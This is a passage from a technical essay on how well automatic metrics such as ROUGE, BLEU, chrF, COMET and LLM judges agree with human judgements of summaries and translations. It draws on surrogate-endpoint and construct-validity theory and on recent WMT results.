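One likely reason is that preference training had removed many of the obvious faults that ROUGE detects, leaving differences in accuracy and emphasis that it misses. The summaries may also have become more alike, which would make them harder for any judge to compare. But this similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because the team's reward models still agreed with people 62% of the time on such summaries.

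### How much one comparison is worth

These percentages become easier to interpret as likelihood ratios. Take two summaries, A and B, where ROUGE is higher for A. With 57% agreement, ROUGE would favour A 57% of the time if A were the one people prefer, and 43% of the time if they preferred B. (This assumes that the metric errs equally often in both directions, and it ignores ties.) The likelihood ratio is

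0.57 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 1.3

and multiplying the prior odds by it gives the new odds. A reader who began at 50% should move to 57%. One who already had other reasons to be 80% confident in A should move to 84%. With 50% agreement the ratio is 1, and the ROUGE scores should change nobody's mind. For comparison, the 73% agreement between OpenAI's own researchers gives a ratio of 2.7, so even one careful person's verdict on a single pair is only moderate evidence of what another would prefer.

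The best reason to trust a weak metric over a large test set is that small ratios multiply if the metric's errors are independent from one article to the next. Suppose, for simplicity, that one of two systems is better on every article, and that ROUGE scores the new system higher on 60 articles out of 100 and the old one higher on 40. Forty of the new system's wins cancel its forty losses, and the remaining twenty, at about 1.33 each, give 1.33²⁰, or odds of about 280 to 1 in its favour.

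Everything in that calculation depends on the word "independent". The outputs of one model share its habits. If training has made the new system's summaries a little longer, or a little closer to the references' phrasing, the same cause may lie behind many of the 60 wins. In general, if the metric's errors on any two outputs have a correlation of ρ, then M outputs reduce the uncertainty of the average only as much as

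M ÷ [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

independent outputs would. Even with ρ at 0.05, a thousand outputs are worth about 20 independent ones, and a million are still worth only 20.

Measurement theory, the body of ideas that psychologists and educators use for designing tests, calls the errors that average out random and the shared ones systematic. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, brought the distinction to generated text and showed how to estimate the random part. They define a metric's reliability as the share of the variation in its scores that is not random error. In their data, which cover 17 summarizers and 100 news articles, METEOR had a reliability of 0.966, and the systems' average scores, after normalization, had a standard deviation of 0.38. The expected random error in one system's average is then

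0.38 × √(1 − 0.966) ≈ 0.07

and a METEOR gap smaller than this between two systems means little. A larger gap would probably recur with other articles. Whether it comes from quality is a separate matter.

A shared bias can reverse the sign of a result. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example with an LLM judge that marks each output of a customer-support system as good or bad. Suppose a change to the system raises the true share of good outputs from 63% to 65%. The judge correctly labels 90% of the old version's good outputs and 95% of its bad ones. On the new version's outputs, it still correctly labels 95% of the bad ones but only 87% of the good ones, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar. The judge will then pass 58.55% of the old outputs and 58.30% of the new, so a real gain of 2 points looks like a loss of a quarter of a point. If the judge had the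 same error rates on both versions, even a fairly inaccurate one would have shown a gain, though smaller than the true one.

### Past correlations and new training methods

The usual reply to doubts about a metric is that it has correlated well with human judgement across many systems. A small model shows why this is not enough. Let the change in a system's overlap score be

change in score = a × (change in quality) + b × (change in stylistic similarity to the reference)

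and suppose that a = 1 and b = 2. The following figures are invented.

| | Quality | Similarity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past system 1 | +1 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Past system 2 | +2 | +1 | +4 |
| Past system 3 | +3 | +1.5 | +6 |
| New method, better text | +3 | −2 | −1 |
| New method, worse text | −1 | +2 | +3 |

Across the past systems, score and quality are perfectly correlated. They would also be perfectly correlated if a were 0 and the metric responded only to similarity, because quality and similarity always moved together in those systems. That is plausible for systems that learned by imitating references, since each advance tended to make the text both better and closer to the reference. Preference training can raise quality while lowering similarity. A model that learns to write better answers in its own words, gaining 3 in quality and losing 2 in similarity, gets a lower score. With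 these values of a and b, the score falls whenever the loss of similarity is more than half the gain in quality.

Something like this may explain the PRO results, where BLEU followed reward across the untuned models but not across versions of one model. Schultzberg constructs an extreme case with two groups of product changes. Within each group, the offline score does not predict the effect on users, but pooling the groups gives a squared correlation of 0.81.

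Medical statisticians have argued over this problem since at least the 1980s. A surrogate endpoint is a quick or cheap measurement that replaces the outcome doctors care about, such as tumour response in place of survival. Some statisticians had accepted a surrogate that correlated well with the outcome. *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (Prentice, 1989) set a much stricter standard, under which a test of whether treatments differ on the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether they differ on the true outcome. To meet this standard, Prentice required that the surrogate carry some information about the outcome and that, once a patient's surrogate history is known, knowing the treatment adds no information about the risk of the outcome.

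Applied to text, the criterion requires that a preference-trained summary with a ROUGE score of 30 be, on average, exactly as good as a supervised summary with the same score. The criterion fails badly in the additive model. If the new method lowers similarity by 2, its outputs are 4 units better than the old system's at the same score. Researchers could test the criterion directly by pairing equal-scoring outputs from the two models and asking people which they prefer.

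Prentice also stressed that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might be a suitable surrogate for heart disease when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a metric's success with supervised systems is a poor guide to how it will behave with a method that works differently.

In the worst case, which Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that satisfy several of the formal definitions then in use. The last row of the table is a similar case, with a higher score and worse text. The parallel is inexact because lowering someone's blood pressure may itself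 protect the heart, whereas raising a ROUGE score does nothing by itself to make a summary good. If anything, this makes ROUGE a worse surrogate than blood pressure, since ROUGE scores and quality can be linked only through shared causes.

In cancer research, a measure can correlate with patients' outcomes and still be a poor predictor of a treatment's effect on those outcomes. Some breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery have no invasive cancer left by the time of the operation, which is called a complete response. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses an analysis of complete response in 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients who had a complete response ran less than half the risk of a relapse or similar event (a hazard ratio of 0.44). But across the trials, how much a treatment raised the rate of complete response accounted for only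 about 3% of the variation in how much it improved event-free survival (R² = 0.03, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.25).

One explanation Buyse and colleagues give is that low-risk patients tend to do well on both measures whatever the treatment. Similarly, any system may write a good summary of an article that is easy to summarize and get a high ROUGE score for it. This alone would produce a correlation between ROUGE and quality across articles.

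Surrogates sometimes work. In eight trials of treatment after surgery for early HER2-positive breast cancer, the effect on disease-free survival predicted the effect on overall survival well, with an R² of 0.85. But such a relationship can weaken as medicine changes. For advanced colorectal cancer, the R² between the effects on progression-free and overall survival was 0.98 in ten older trials and 0.46 in a more recent analysis of 22 trials, possibly because doctors had more treatments available once the disease progressed.

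The corresponding evidence for an overlap metric would be a collection of past training changes, each with measured changes in the score and in human preference. Schultzberg argues that neither agreement on individual outputs nor agreement on the ranking of different models can replace this evidence, and tried the method on 183 tests of alternative news headlines. An LLM judge rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the tests recorded how often people clicked. Both measurements had modest random error, yet the judge's ratings accounted for about 2% of the variation in the effects on clicks. The result shows that a precise score can be nearly useless for a purpose it doesn't fit, though it isn't very surprising, since clarity and clicks are different things.

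### Checking an instrument without a perfect standard

The discussion so far has treated human judgement as the true outcome, which gives it too much credit. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, point out that studies of generated text define their criteria inconsistently, often give raters vague instructions, and then use the ratings as a gold standard. In the summary ratings that Xiao and colleagues examined, the rank correlation between the same expert's marks for coherence and relevance was 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as high as the correlation between two experts' marks for coherence (0.69 to 0.81). The experts may have been giving something like a single overall impression for both criteria.

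If people are inconsistent, a defender of BLEU might argue that a disagreement between BLEU and the raters counts against the raters. Psychologists have long had to deal with such claims, because nobody can look up a person's true anxiety or intelligence. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out how to check a test when no available standard is fully adequate. The investigator states what the quality is supposed to be, works out how a measure of it should behave in many different situations, and checks whether the test behaves that way. This can justify trusting a test over the judgements first used to support it. For example, people originally judged temperature by touch, and they first trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with them. It later replaced touch as the standard because observers agreed well about its readings, melting points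 came out nearly the same from sample to sample, and physicists eventually had a theory of why heat makes mercury expand.

BLEU always gives the same text the same score, whereas Xiao and colleagues found that G-Eval, a metric based on an LLM judge, was less stable when they ran it twice. But a measure of quality should also hardly move when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning, and should drop when someone makes the sentence false. In the constructed example of the company cutting jobs, BLEU scored the false near-copy far above the true paraphrase.

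Stiennon and colleagues ran checks of this kind on their reward model. When they swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, the larger version of the model preferred the original 97% of the time. They also had raters make small edits that improved a summary. The model preferred the edited version in 83% of cases, and a separate group of people did so in 84%. When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the figures fell to 63% for the model and 76% for people. This exposed a bias towards length without anyone needing to know the true quality of any summary.

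Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when they work in different ways. BLEU and ROUGE both count shared words, so a rise in both is little more evidence than a rise in one. A good correlation with human ratings also may not show which quality a metric measures. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, the version of G-Eval meant to measure coherence correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but at 0.75 with both their fluency ratings and their relevance ratings.

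Cronbach and Meehl describe another check, taken from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, that suits preference training well. When coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test, the rise supports the test's validity if their schoolwork improves too, but if only their test-taking improves, the test is a poor measure of intellectual ability. Training a model on ChatGPT's answers was coaching in this sense, and it raised BLEU substantially only where ChatGPT had also rewritten the references.

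## Does ROUGE track human judgements of summaries?

ROUGE's reputation comes from tests on data from the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), a yearly contest in which research groups submitted summarizers and assessors graded the output. Lin averaged each system's ROUGE scores over many documents and compared the averages with the assessors' grades. The correlations were high, with some close to 1 for short summaries of single articles. The assessors had graded how much of a human-written summary's content each system covered, which is close to what ROUGE measures. Later studies changed the level of analysis, the systems and the question raters were asked, and found much weaker correlations.

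### From whole systems to single summaries

Böhm and colleagues tested ROUGE on individual summaries. For each of 500 news articles, five crowd workers rated four machine summaries and the reference summary from −1 to 1. The average rating had a rank correlation of 0.29 with ROUGE-1, 0.26 with ROUGE-2 and 0.27 with ROUGE-L. BLEU, METEOR and two measures based on neural representations of the text did little better, at 0.26 to 0.33. A reward model that the team trained on the same kind of ratings reached 0.51 on articles held out from training.

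They also tested how well the metrics identified good summaries, meaning those with an average rating of at least 0.5 that ranked in the top two for their article. Of the summaries ROUGE-2 classed as good, 41% were good by the raters' scores, and these made up 44% of all the good ones. For the learned reward, the figures were 56% and 61%. The 2,500 summaries include the references, which may have distorted the results somewhat, because a reference compared with itself gets a perfect ROUGE score however people rate it.

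*Neural Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues, 2019) reports even weaker correlations. Thirteen recent systems summarised 100 CNN and Daily Mail articles, and five people rated each summary for relevance, factual consistency, fluency and coherence. The Pearson correlations between ROUGE-1 and these ratings were 0.06 to 0.08. The researchers suspected that noise in the fine-grained scores partly explained the weak correlations, so they also compared the model rankings that the two sets of scores produced. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was about 0.3. Without ties, this means that the rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs.

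Two other studies reached similar conclusions about whole systems. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari and colleagues, 2020) found that conclusions about metrics drawn from older contest data did not always hold for modern summarizers. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) looked only at pairs of systems whose ROUGE scores differed by the small amounts that papers commonly report. Its best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE and human judgement for these pairs was near zero.

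### Why the studies disagree

The level of analysis explains a good deal, since averaging over documents removes noise, but ROUGE can also put whole systems in the wrong order. Böhm and colleagues had five readers rate summaries of 30 articles. The summaries came from three systems that copy sentences from the source. The system with the highest published ROUGE-1 score (41.5) got the lowest average rating, 1.66 out of 3, and the system with the lowest score (39.6) got the highest rating, 2.52. The third was in between on both. The system with the highest ROUGE-1 score wrote about ten tokens more per summary than the others, and Böhm and colleagues attribute its higher score to this, citing evidence that longer summaries get higher ROUGE scores in this range of lengths. That system also repeated sentences in 4 of its 30 summaries, which readers disliked.

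Metrics rank systems more reliably when some of the systems are much worse than others. The 13 systems in the study by Kryściński and colleagues had ROUGE-1 scores between 39.53 and 41.59. The lead-3 baseline, which copies the first three sentences of each article, scored 40.24, higher than several of them. When scores are this close, small biases in ROUGE can easily reverse the order of two systems. Comparisons between preference-training methods often have the same problem, since the methods usually start from the same model.

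The type of summary matters too. τ was between 0.42 and 0.49 for the three systems in the study that copied sentences (extractive summarizers), but between 0.28 and 0.32 for the ten that wrote their own (abstractive summarizers). This is expected of a metric that counts exact words. Extractive summaries of the same article differ mainly in which sentences they include, and overlap with the reference gives some indication of that, but abstractive summaries can cover the same facts in different words. The comparison is rough, though, because it includes only three extractive systems.

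Kryściński and colleagues wanted the judgement of an average English speaker, whereas OpenAI's researchers trained their raters, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the least accurate. Inconsistent ratings lower the correlation of every metric. If the ratings have a reliability of R, even a perfect metric should not be expected to correlate with them at more than √R. An earlier study by Owczarzak and colleagues, which Kryściński and colleagues cite, found that rankings of whole systems remained stable despite inconsistency between raters, but that metrics correlated better with ratings of single summaries when the raters were more consistent.

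Noisy ratings can therefore explain some of the low figures, but not ROUGE's result in the study by Böhm and colleagues. The learned reward reached 0.51 on the same ratings, so ROUGE missed much of what was predictable in them.

### Summaries from a preference-trained model

The most relevant evidence for preference training comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who measured how often several automatic scores agreed with a human rater on which of two summaries was better. Both summaries came from the same model with the same sampling settings, so a score could not do well merely by separating better models from worse ones. The "copying" score is higher for the summary that repeats more of the source, and the "length" score is higher for the longer one. The models had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters.

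| Source of both summaries | ROUGE | Length | Copying | Reward model (6.7B) | Another rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised 1.3B, Reddit | 57.7% | 54.4% | 58.0% | 70.8% | 68.6% |
| Supervised 6.7B, Reddit | 56.9% | 56.9% | 56.4% | 69.7% | 70.8% |
| Preference-trained 6.7B, Reddit | 49.9% | 55.8% | 52.7% | 62.3% | 60.4% |
| Supervised 6.7B, news | 55.2% | 62.4% | 49.6% | 66.5% | 66.9% |

ROUGE predicted human judgements poorly even for the supervised models' summaries. On Reddit posts it did about as well as always choosing the longer summary, and on news it did clearly worse. On the preference-trained model's summaries it did no better than random guessing. Between the two larger Reddit models, its agreement with human judgements fell from 56.9% to 49.9%, with standard errors of 0.6 and 2.1 points. That fall is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

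It is less clear that preference training made ROUGE in particular worse, because every judge except length did noticeably worse on the preference-trained model's pairs. The reward model lost 7.4 points, slightly more than ROUGE. Agreement between raters fell by half relative to chance, from 20.8 points above it on the supervised 6.7B model's pairs to 10.4 on these, although the second figure has a standard error of 5.9. The pairs were probably just harder. If ROUGE's lead over chance had also halved, it would have scored about 53.5%. The observed 49.9% is about 1.7 standard errors lower, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The figures do show that ROUGE started with only a small lead over chance and had none on the kind of summaries that preference training produces.

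At least three raters judged some of the pairs, and their majority verdict is a less noisy standard than a single rater's. ROUGE matched the majority in 75% of news pairs and 67% of pairs from the supervised 6.7B model, so the raters' noise explains part of its poor agreement with single raters. On the preference-trained model's pairs, it matched the majority only 35% of the time. The standard error of that figure is 10.5 points, which corresponds to about 20 pairs, too few to conclude that ROUGE had become worse than chance.

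These tests compare summaries from one model, but papers on preference training usually compare different models. ROUGE also got that comparison wrong. Raters preferred summaries from the preference-trained 1.3B model to the Reddit references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Yet the preference-trained models scored slightly lower on ROUGE than the supervised ones.

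This ordering held when the models always chose the most probable next token, as they did in the human evaluation. When the researchers raised the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, the preference-trained models scored higher on ROUGE. Researchers could therefore have reported either a gain or a loss in ROUGE from the same training, depending on the temperature they chose.

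The human preferences also need some correction for length. Preference-trained summaries were longer, and length accounted for about a third of their advantage over the supervised ones at 6.7B parameters. With length held constant, raters still preferred the larger preference-trained model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

### Choosing the best of many summaries

Stiennon and colleagues used a best-of-N test to check whether the summaries a metric scores highest are any good, which agreement on ordinary pairs does not reveal. They took N summaries of each post from the supervised 1.3B model, with N up to 2,048, and kept the one scored highest by ROUGE or by one of three reward models. The test requires no further training, and it depends only on how a metric ranks the candidates, so the metrics' different scales do not matter.

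If a metric tracks quality, the highest-scoring of N summaries should improve as N grows. With ROUGE, quality peaked early and at a low level.

The amount of optimization in this test is small. Choosing the best of N shifts the output away from the original model by a KL divergence of

ln N − (N − 1) ÷ N

which is 1.2 for N = 8 and 6.6 for N = 2,048. The final reinforcement-learned models had moved by 14 to 18. ROUGE thus stopped being useful under less pressure than ordinary preference training applies. Böhm and colleagues had seen a likely reason in their own data, where summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as those with lower ratings. A metric that cannot recognize the best summaries will choose among them by something else, such as length or a lucky match in wording.

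This is mainly an argument against using ROUGE as a training target. Böhm and colleagues point out that a reward has to separate the best summaries from mediocre ones, while an evaluation metric has to rank summaries of all levels of quality. A metric could rank the full range tolerably and still fail to pick out the best. But once models are good, most comparisons between them are between good summaries, so an evaluation metric needs the same ability as a reward.

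### Using ROUGE to vouch for the baseline

Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless used ROUGE to check their supervised baseline, since their result would mean little if the models they compared against were poor. They ran the same supervised training on CNN and Daily Mail articles and compared the scores with published ones. Their 6.7B model scored 42.49 on ROUGE-1, 19.84 on ROUGE-2 and 39.53 on ROUGE-L. The best abstractive system from mid-2019 scored 42.04, 19.77 and 39.42, and newer systems such as Google's T5 scored higher than both. Stiennon and colleagues concluded from this that their baseline was strong.

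This use of ROUGE is mostly consistent with the paper's criticism of it. All of these models had learned to imitate the same references, and ROUGE measures how closely they succeeded. If the training code had been faulty, the score would probably have been well below the published ones. The paper's main conclusion rests on human comparisons and doesn't depend on the ROUGE table. However, the table is only an indirect check of the training code, because it covers news and the main experiment used Reddit posts.

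On a seven-point scale, raters gave the supervised news model an average of 5.4, T5 5.9, and the lead-3 baseline 6.2. T5 also scores higher than the supervised model on ROUGE, but lead-3 comes last, with a score of 40.24 reported by Kryściński and colleagues. The lead-3 summaries were much longer, which accounts for a good part of their advantage with raters, so the table should not be read as evidence that they were good.

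### When the reference is poor

Raters also preferred lead-3 to the references, by 6.23 to 5.54. Adjusting for length reduced the gap, but lead-3 still scored slightly higher, at 5.68. This surprised Stiennon and colleagues, who went through the judgements themselves. In 20 of 143 cases, raters had scored lead-3 at least three points higher. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The references are the "highlights" that the news sites printed with each story, often for readers who had already seen the headline.

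One of the paper's random examples shows the effect on ROUGE. A Daily Mail story reported that a Dutch technology firm had hired pole-dancing robots for an event in London. The 25-word reference describes what the robots are made of and who first built them, but doesn't mention the firm or the event, and a rater gave it 3 out of 7. The supervised news model had learned to write such highlights, and its summary also covers the robots' materials and origin. It contains 16 of the reference's 25 words, a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.64, and the rater gave it 4. The preference-trained model wrote one sentence about the firm hiring the robots for its event. That sentence shares only the word "robots" with the reference, so its recall is 0.04, but it scored 5.

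Some references are not summaries. Kryściński and colleagues found obvious faults, such as links to other stories or leftover web code, in about 4% of the references in the CNN and Daily Mail test set.

Even a careful reference summary reflects only one person's choice of what matters. In one test, five people each summarized the same articles and marked the sentences they had relied on. At least three of them agreed on an average of only 0.6 sentences per article, out of nearly 17. Giving them three questions that the summary had to answer raised this to 1.4. Most summarization datasets give no such guidance, so a system can choose sensible content that differs from the reference.

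Adding more references did not help with this in the same study, although in theory it should. The correlation of ROUGE-1 with relevance was 0.07 with one reference, 0.03 with five and 0.05 with ten. For extractive systems, the correlation of ROUGE-2 with coherence fell from 0.17 to 0.05. Kryściński and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it. Perhaps, with more references, a summary gets credit for mentioning anything that any reference writer chose to include, which makes the scores of different systems more alike.

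Models that follow written instructions exposed the problem, because they did not learn their style from these highlights. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) had people compare summaries that GPT-3 wrote from a simple prompt with summaries from systems trained on the standard datasets. People clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries, which had much lower ROUGE scores. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) hired freelance writers to produce better references. Raters judged the best models' summaries about as good as the freelancers', and the researchers concluded that earlier studies had underestimated human writers because the standard references were poor.

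A drop in a preference-trained model's ROUGE score on news may be a sign of improvement. A supervised model raises its score by imitating the highlights used as reference summaries, including their tendency to leave out the main point. Preference training can remove that tendency, which lowers the score.

### Other domains and longer documents

Most of this evidence concerns news articles and Reddit posts. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 metrics with human ratings on seven datasets, which also cover scientific papers, government reports and patents. In one of these datasets, SummEval (Fabbri and colleagues, 2021), crowd workers and experts rated summaries of 100 news articles. Two others, called QAGS, contain only judgements of factual consistency. The table gives τ for ROUGE-L, with asterisks marking statistical significance at the 5% level.

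| Dataset | Accuracy | Coverage or relevance | Coherence or clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news) | 0.55* | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| QAGS (CNN and Daily Mail) | 0.30* | – | – |
| QAGS (XSUM news) | −0.02 | – | – |
| Reddit posts | 0.24* | 0.28* | 0.09* |
| Scientific papers | 0.39 | 0.33 | – |
| Government reports | −0.06 | 0.55* | – |
| Patents | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that overlap metrics have weak or negative correlations with human judgement. For ROUGE, "weak and erratic" would be more accurate, since the strongly negative figures are mostly for BLEU, which had a τ of −0.61 with accuracy on the scientific papers. ROUGE-L did about as well as BERTScore on several of the datasets. ROUGE was weakest at measuring how well a summary reads. On SummEval its τ with fluency was 0.31, while a majority vote of three LLM judges reached 0.76. The LLM judges lost this advantage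 on longer documents. On the accuracy of scientific paper summaries, the best combination of judges reached 0.40, about the same as ROUGE-L, while a metric designed to detect contradictions reached 0.70.

The rows of the table are hard to compare because the paper does not state whether the correlations are between systems or between single summaries, and this seems to vary. On the patents, the accuracy coefficient for every metric other than the LLM judges is a multiple of 0.2, as a ranking of five systems would produce. With so few systems, even 0.80 is not significant. Each QAGS set contains summaries from only one model, so its correlations must be between single summaries.

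More seriously, Nguyen and colleagues do not specify which text they compared the summaries with when they computed ROUGE. They describe their evaluation as reference-free, mention no references for the patents, and attribute some systems' high ROUGE scores to copying whole sentences from the source. If they computed ROUGE against the source document, the patent result would show that better systems copied more, perhaps because exact terms matter in patents, as the researchers suggest. It would not show that ROUGE against a reference works well for patents.

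The effect of length is also smaller than it looks, because the paper's word counts are almost certainly character counts. It gives averages of 27,631 words for government reports and 3,756 words for Reddit posts, but OpenAI's dataset excluded posts of more than 512 tokens. If the figures are characters, the reports would average roughly 4,500 words.

Because collecting new human ratings for every domain is expensive, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) tested a substitute in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*. They had a language model degrade reference texts to six specified degrees, from harmless paraphrase to severe fabrication, and measured whether each metric's score fell as the damage increased. They then checked whether this test ranked the metrics in the same order as human ratings did. For question answering, the two rankings often agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9 in several settings.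 For news summaries, the correlation was 0.83 when one model altered the texts and 0.04 when another did, so human ratings are still needed to find out whether ROUGE works for a new kind of summary.

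## Do BLEU and learned metrics track human judgements of translations?

References suit translation better than summarization, because a translator has to convey everything in the source instead of choosing what to include. Two good translations should therefore differ only in wording, though the wording can vary a great deal. Koehn (2011) shows ten translations of one Chinese sentence from a 2001 test set, and remarks that translators would produce still more versions if asked again the next day.

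BLEU allows for this variety partly by being loose about word order. Suppose a 20-word translation shares 12 of its 19 pairs of adjacent words with the reference. Splitting the translation at the seven unmatched pairs gives eight pieces, which could be put in any of 8! = 40,320 orders without lowering the score, although most of the results would be nonsense.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006) argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. One of their counterexamples was a rule-based system that people rated well but got a low BLEU score. The competing systems had learned their phrases from human translations, which probably made their wording closer to that of the reference translations.

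Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, reviewed published comparisons of BLEU with human judgements. He concluded that they support using BLEU for diagnostic evaluation of translation systems, but not for judging single texts, testing scientific hypotheses or evaluating generated text other than translations.

### Counting errors instead of asking for a grade

Many translation researchers now collect human ratings with Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which professional translators mark each error in a translation and label its type and severity. The usual scoring subtracts 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, so a passage with one major and two minor errors scores −7. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a cheaper variant in which raters mark errors as minor or major without naming their type, then score the passage from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect").

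In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) had experts use MQM to evaluate the best systems from the 2020 WMT contest. The experts' ranking differed substantially from the crowd workers' and placed human translations clearly ahead of machine ones. Some metrics that use a language model's representations of words agreed with the experts better than the crowd workers did.

BLEU matched expert ratings poorly in the 2022 WMT contest, whose organisers called their report "Stop Using BLEU". According to *Nsanku* (2026), a study of translation into Ghanaian languages, the contest covered four domains, learned metrics significantly outperformed BLEU, and BLEU came near the bottom in every scenario.

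### The 2025 and 2026 contests

The 2025 results were less favourable to learned metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 automatic evaluators with human ratings. At the system level, it used soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a significance test on the human scores gives a p-value for the claim that the first system is better, and a second test does the same for the metric's scores. The metric's accuracy on that pair is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, so p-values of 0.02 and 0.30 give 0.72.

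At the segment level, they used pairwise agreement, with credit for agreeing on a tie. The 2026 contest replaced this with a correlation between score differences, so the segment columns below are not comparable across years. *Hy-MT3*, a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) on the company's translation models, reproduces the 2026 figures given here.

| Metric | Systems, 2025 | Segments, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Segments, 2026 |
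|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 | – | – |
| spBLEU (BLEU on word pieces) | 0.784 | 0.551 | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 (learned) | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi-22 (learned, no reference) | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |

A control metric in the 2025 contest received only the source text and scored 0.509 at the system level. That score is a realistic lower bound, and CometKiwi-22 scored only slightly higher. BLEU scored much higher, and chrF beat COMET-22 at both levels.

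Lavie and colleagues call the strength of the overlap metrics surprising and do not fully explain it. The organisers had chosen texts for their difficulty, the segments were whole paragraphs, and the contest covered more languages than before. COMET-22 was trained on ratings collected years earlier, mostly under easier conditions. Developers had also tuned some of the competing systems on learned metrics. Without those systems, COMET-22 rose to 0.770, which only brought it level with BLEU, at 0.769.

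The best LLM judges led at the system level in both years. On single segments, they were worse than chrF in 2025 but well ahead in 2026, though the new measure may account for some of the change. Not all LLM judges beat conventional metrics in 2026, although *Hy-MT3* claims that they all clearly did. In its own table, a judge built on Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.697 over the two levels, below chrF's 0.746. Size alone doesn't determine whether a judge does better than other metrics, since Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that judges with fewer than 30 billion parameters could outperform traditional neural metrics at the system level.

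The 2026 chrF results should also be treated with some caution. According to the WMT (2026) task description, the references were machine translations that people had corrected, or that the organisers had selected and reviewed automatically. Professional translators wrote the 2025 references from scratch. Corrected machine output keeps much of its original phrasing, so chrF could favour systems that phrase things similarly.

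Poor references make overlap metrics less reliable in translation too. In five of the 2025 language pairs, raters ranked the human reference alone at the top. In three others, including Czech to German, they ranked it around the middle. BLEU's system-level score was 0.151 lower in those three pairs than in the other five, while several LLM judges that used no reference did better there.

### How large a gap do people notice?

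Papers often report gains of about one BLEU point. To interpret such gains, Lavie and colleagues took pairs of systems from 14 language pairs, measured the gap between each pair's metric scores, and tested whether the human scores differed significantly. They then fitted a curve relating the gap to the probability that human scores would significantly favour the system with the higher metric score. They also examined how large a gap must be before the difference in metric scores is itself likely to be statistically significant.

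| Metric | Gap for 80% confidence that people confirm it | Gap for 80% confidence that it is significant on the metric itself |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| COMET-22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 6.1 | 1.5 |

For all four metrics, the first gap is three to four times the second. A gain of 1.5 BLEU points is therefore probably not due to the choice of test sentences, but there is a fair chance that raters would not confirm it. The 0.5-point difference that researchers commonly treat as meaningful is smaller than both gaps.

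The 0.81-point gain from Google's reinforcement learning on BLEU in 2016 does too, which may be why the human ratings did not rise with it.

These thresholds are averages over many languages and kinds of system, so they are only a rough guide. They also depend on the size of the human study, because more ratings would make smaller differences significant. BLEU gives little reason to choose between two systems less than 3 points apart, though one may still be better.

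### Telling good systems apart

Mathur and colleagues (2020) warned in *Tangled up in BLEU* about the effect of outlying systems on correlations. A related problem appears in the human and automatic rankings in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). For translation from English into Bhojpuri, a language of India and Nepal, the automatic ranking used only chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words. Across the 18 human-rated systems, its correlation with the human scores was 0.83, and it correctly identified the top three. Among the eleven systems with human scores between 67 and 84, the correlation was only 0.40. Removing the two worst systems barely changed the overall correlation, so its high value comes from the wide range of quality rather than from one or two failures.

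For most other languages, the automatic ranking combined learned metrics with LLM judges. Among the ten systems that people rated highest for English to Czech, it put 35 of the 45 pairs in the same order as the human scores. For English to Chinese, it matched the human order in only 24 of 43 pairs, leaving out ties. Those ten Chinese systems were within 5 points of one another, while the Czech ones spanned 12. When each of the top ten Chinese systems was paired with each of the eight below them, the automatic ranking matched the human order in 68 of 78 pairs. So even the newer metrics can be close to chance when the systems are about equally good.

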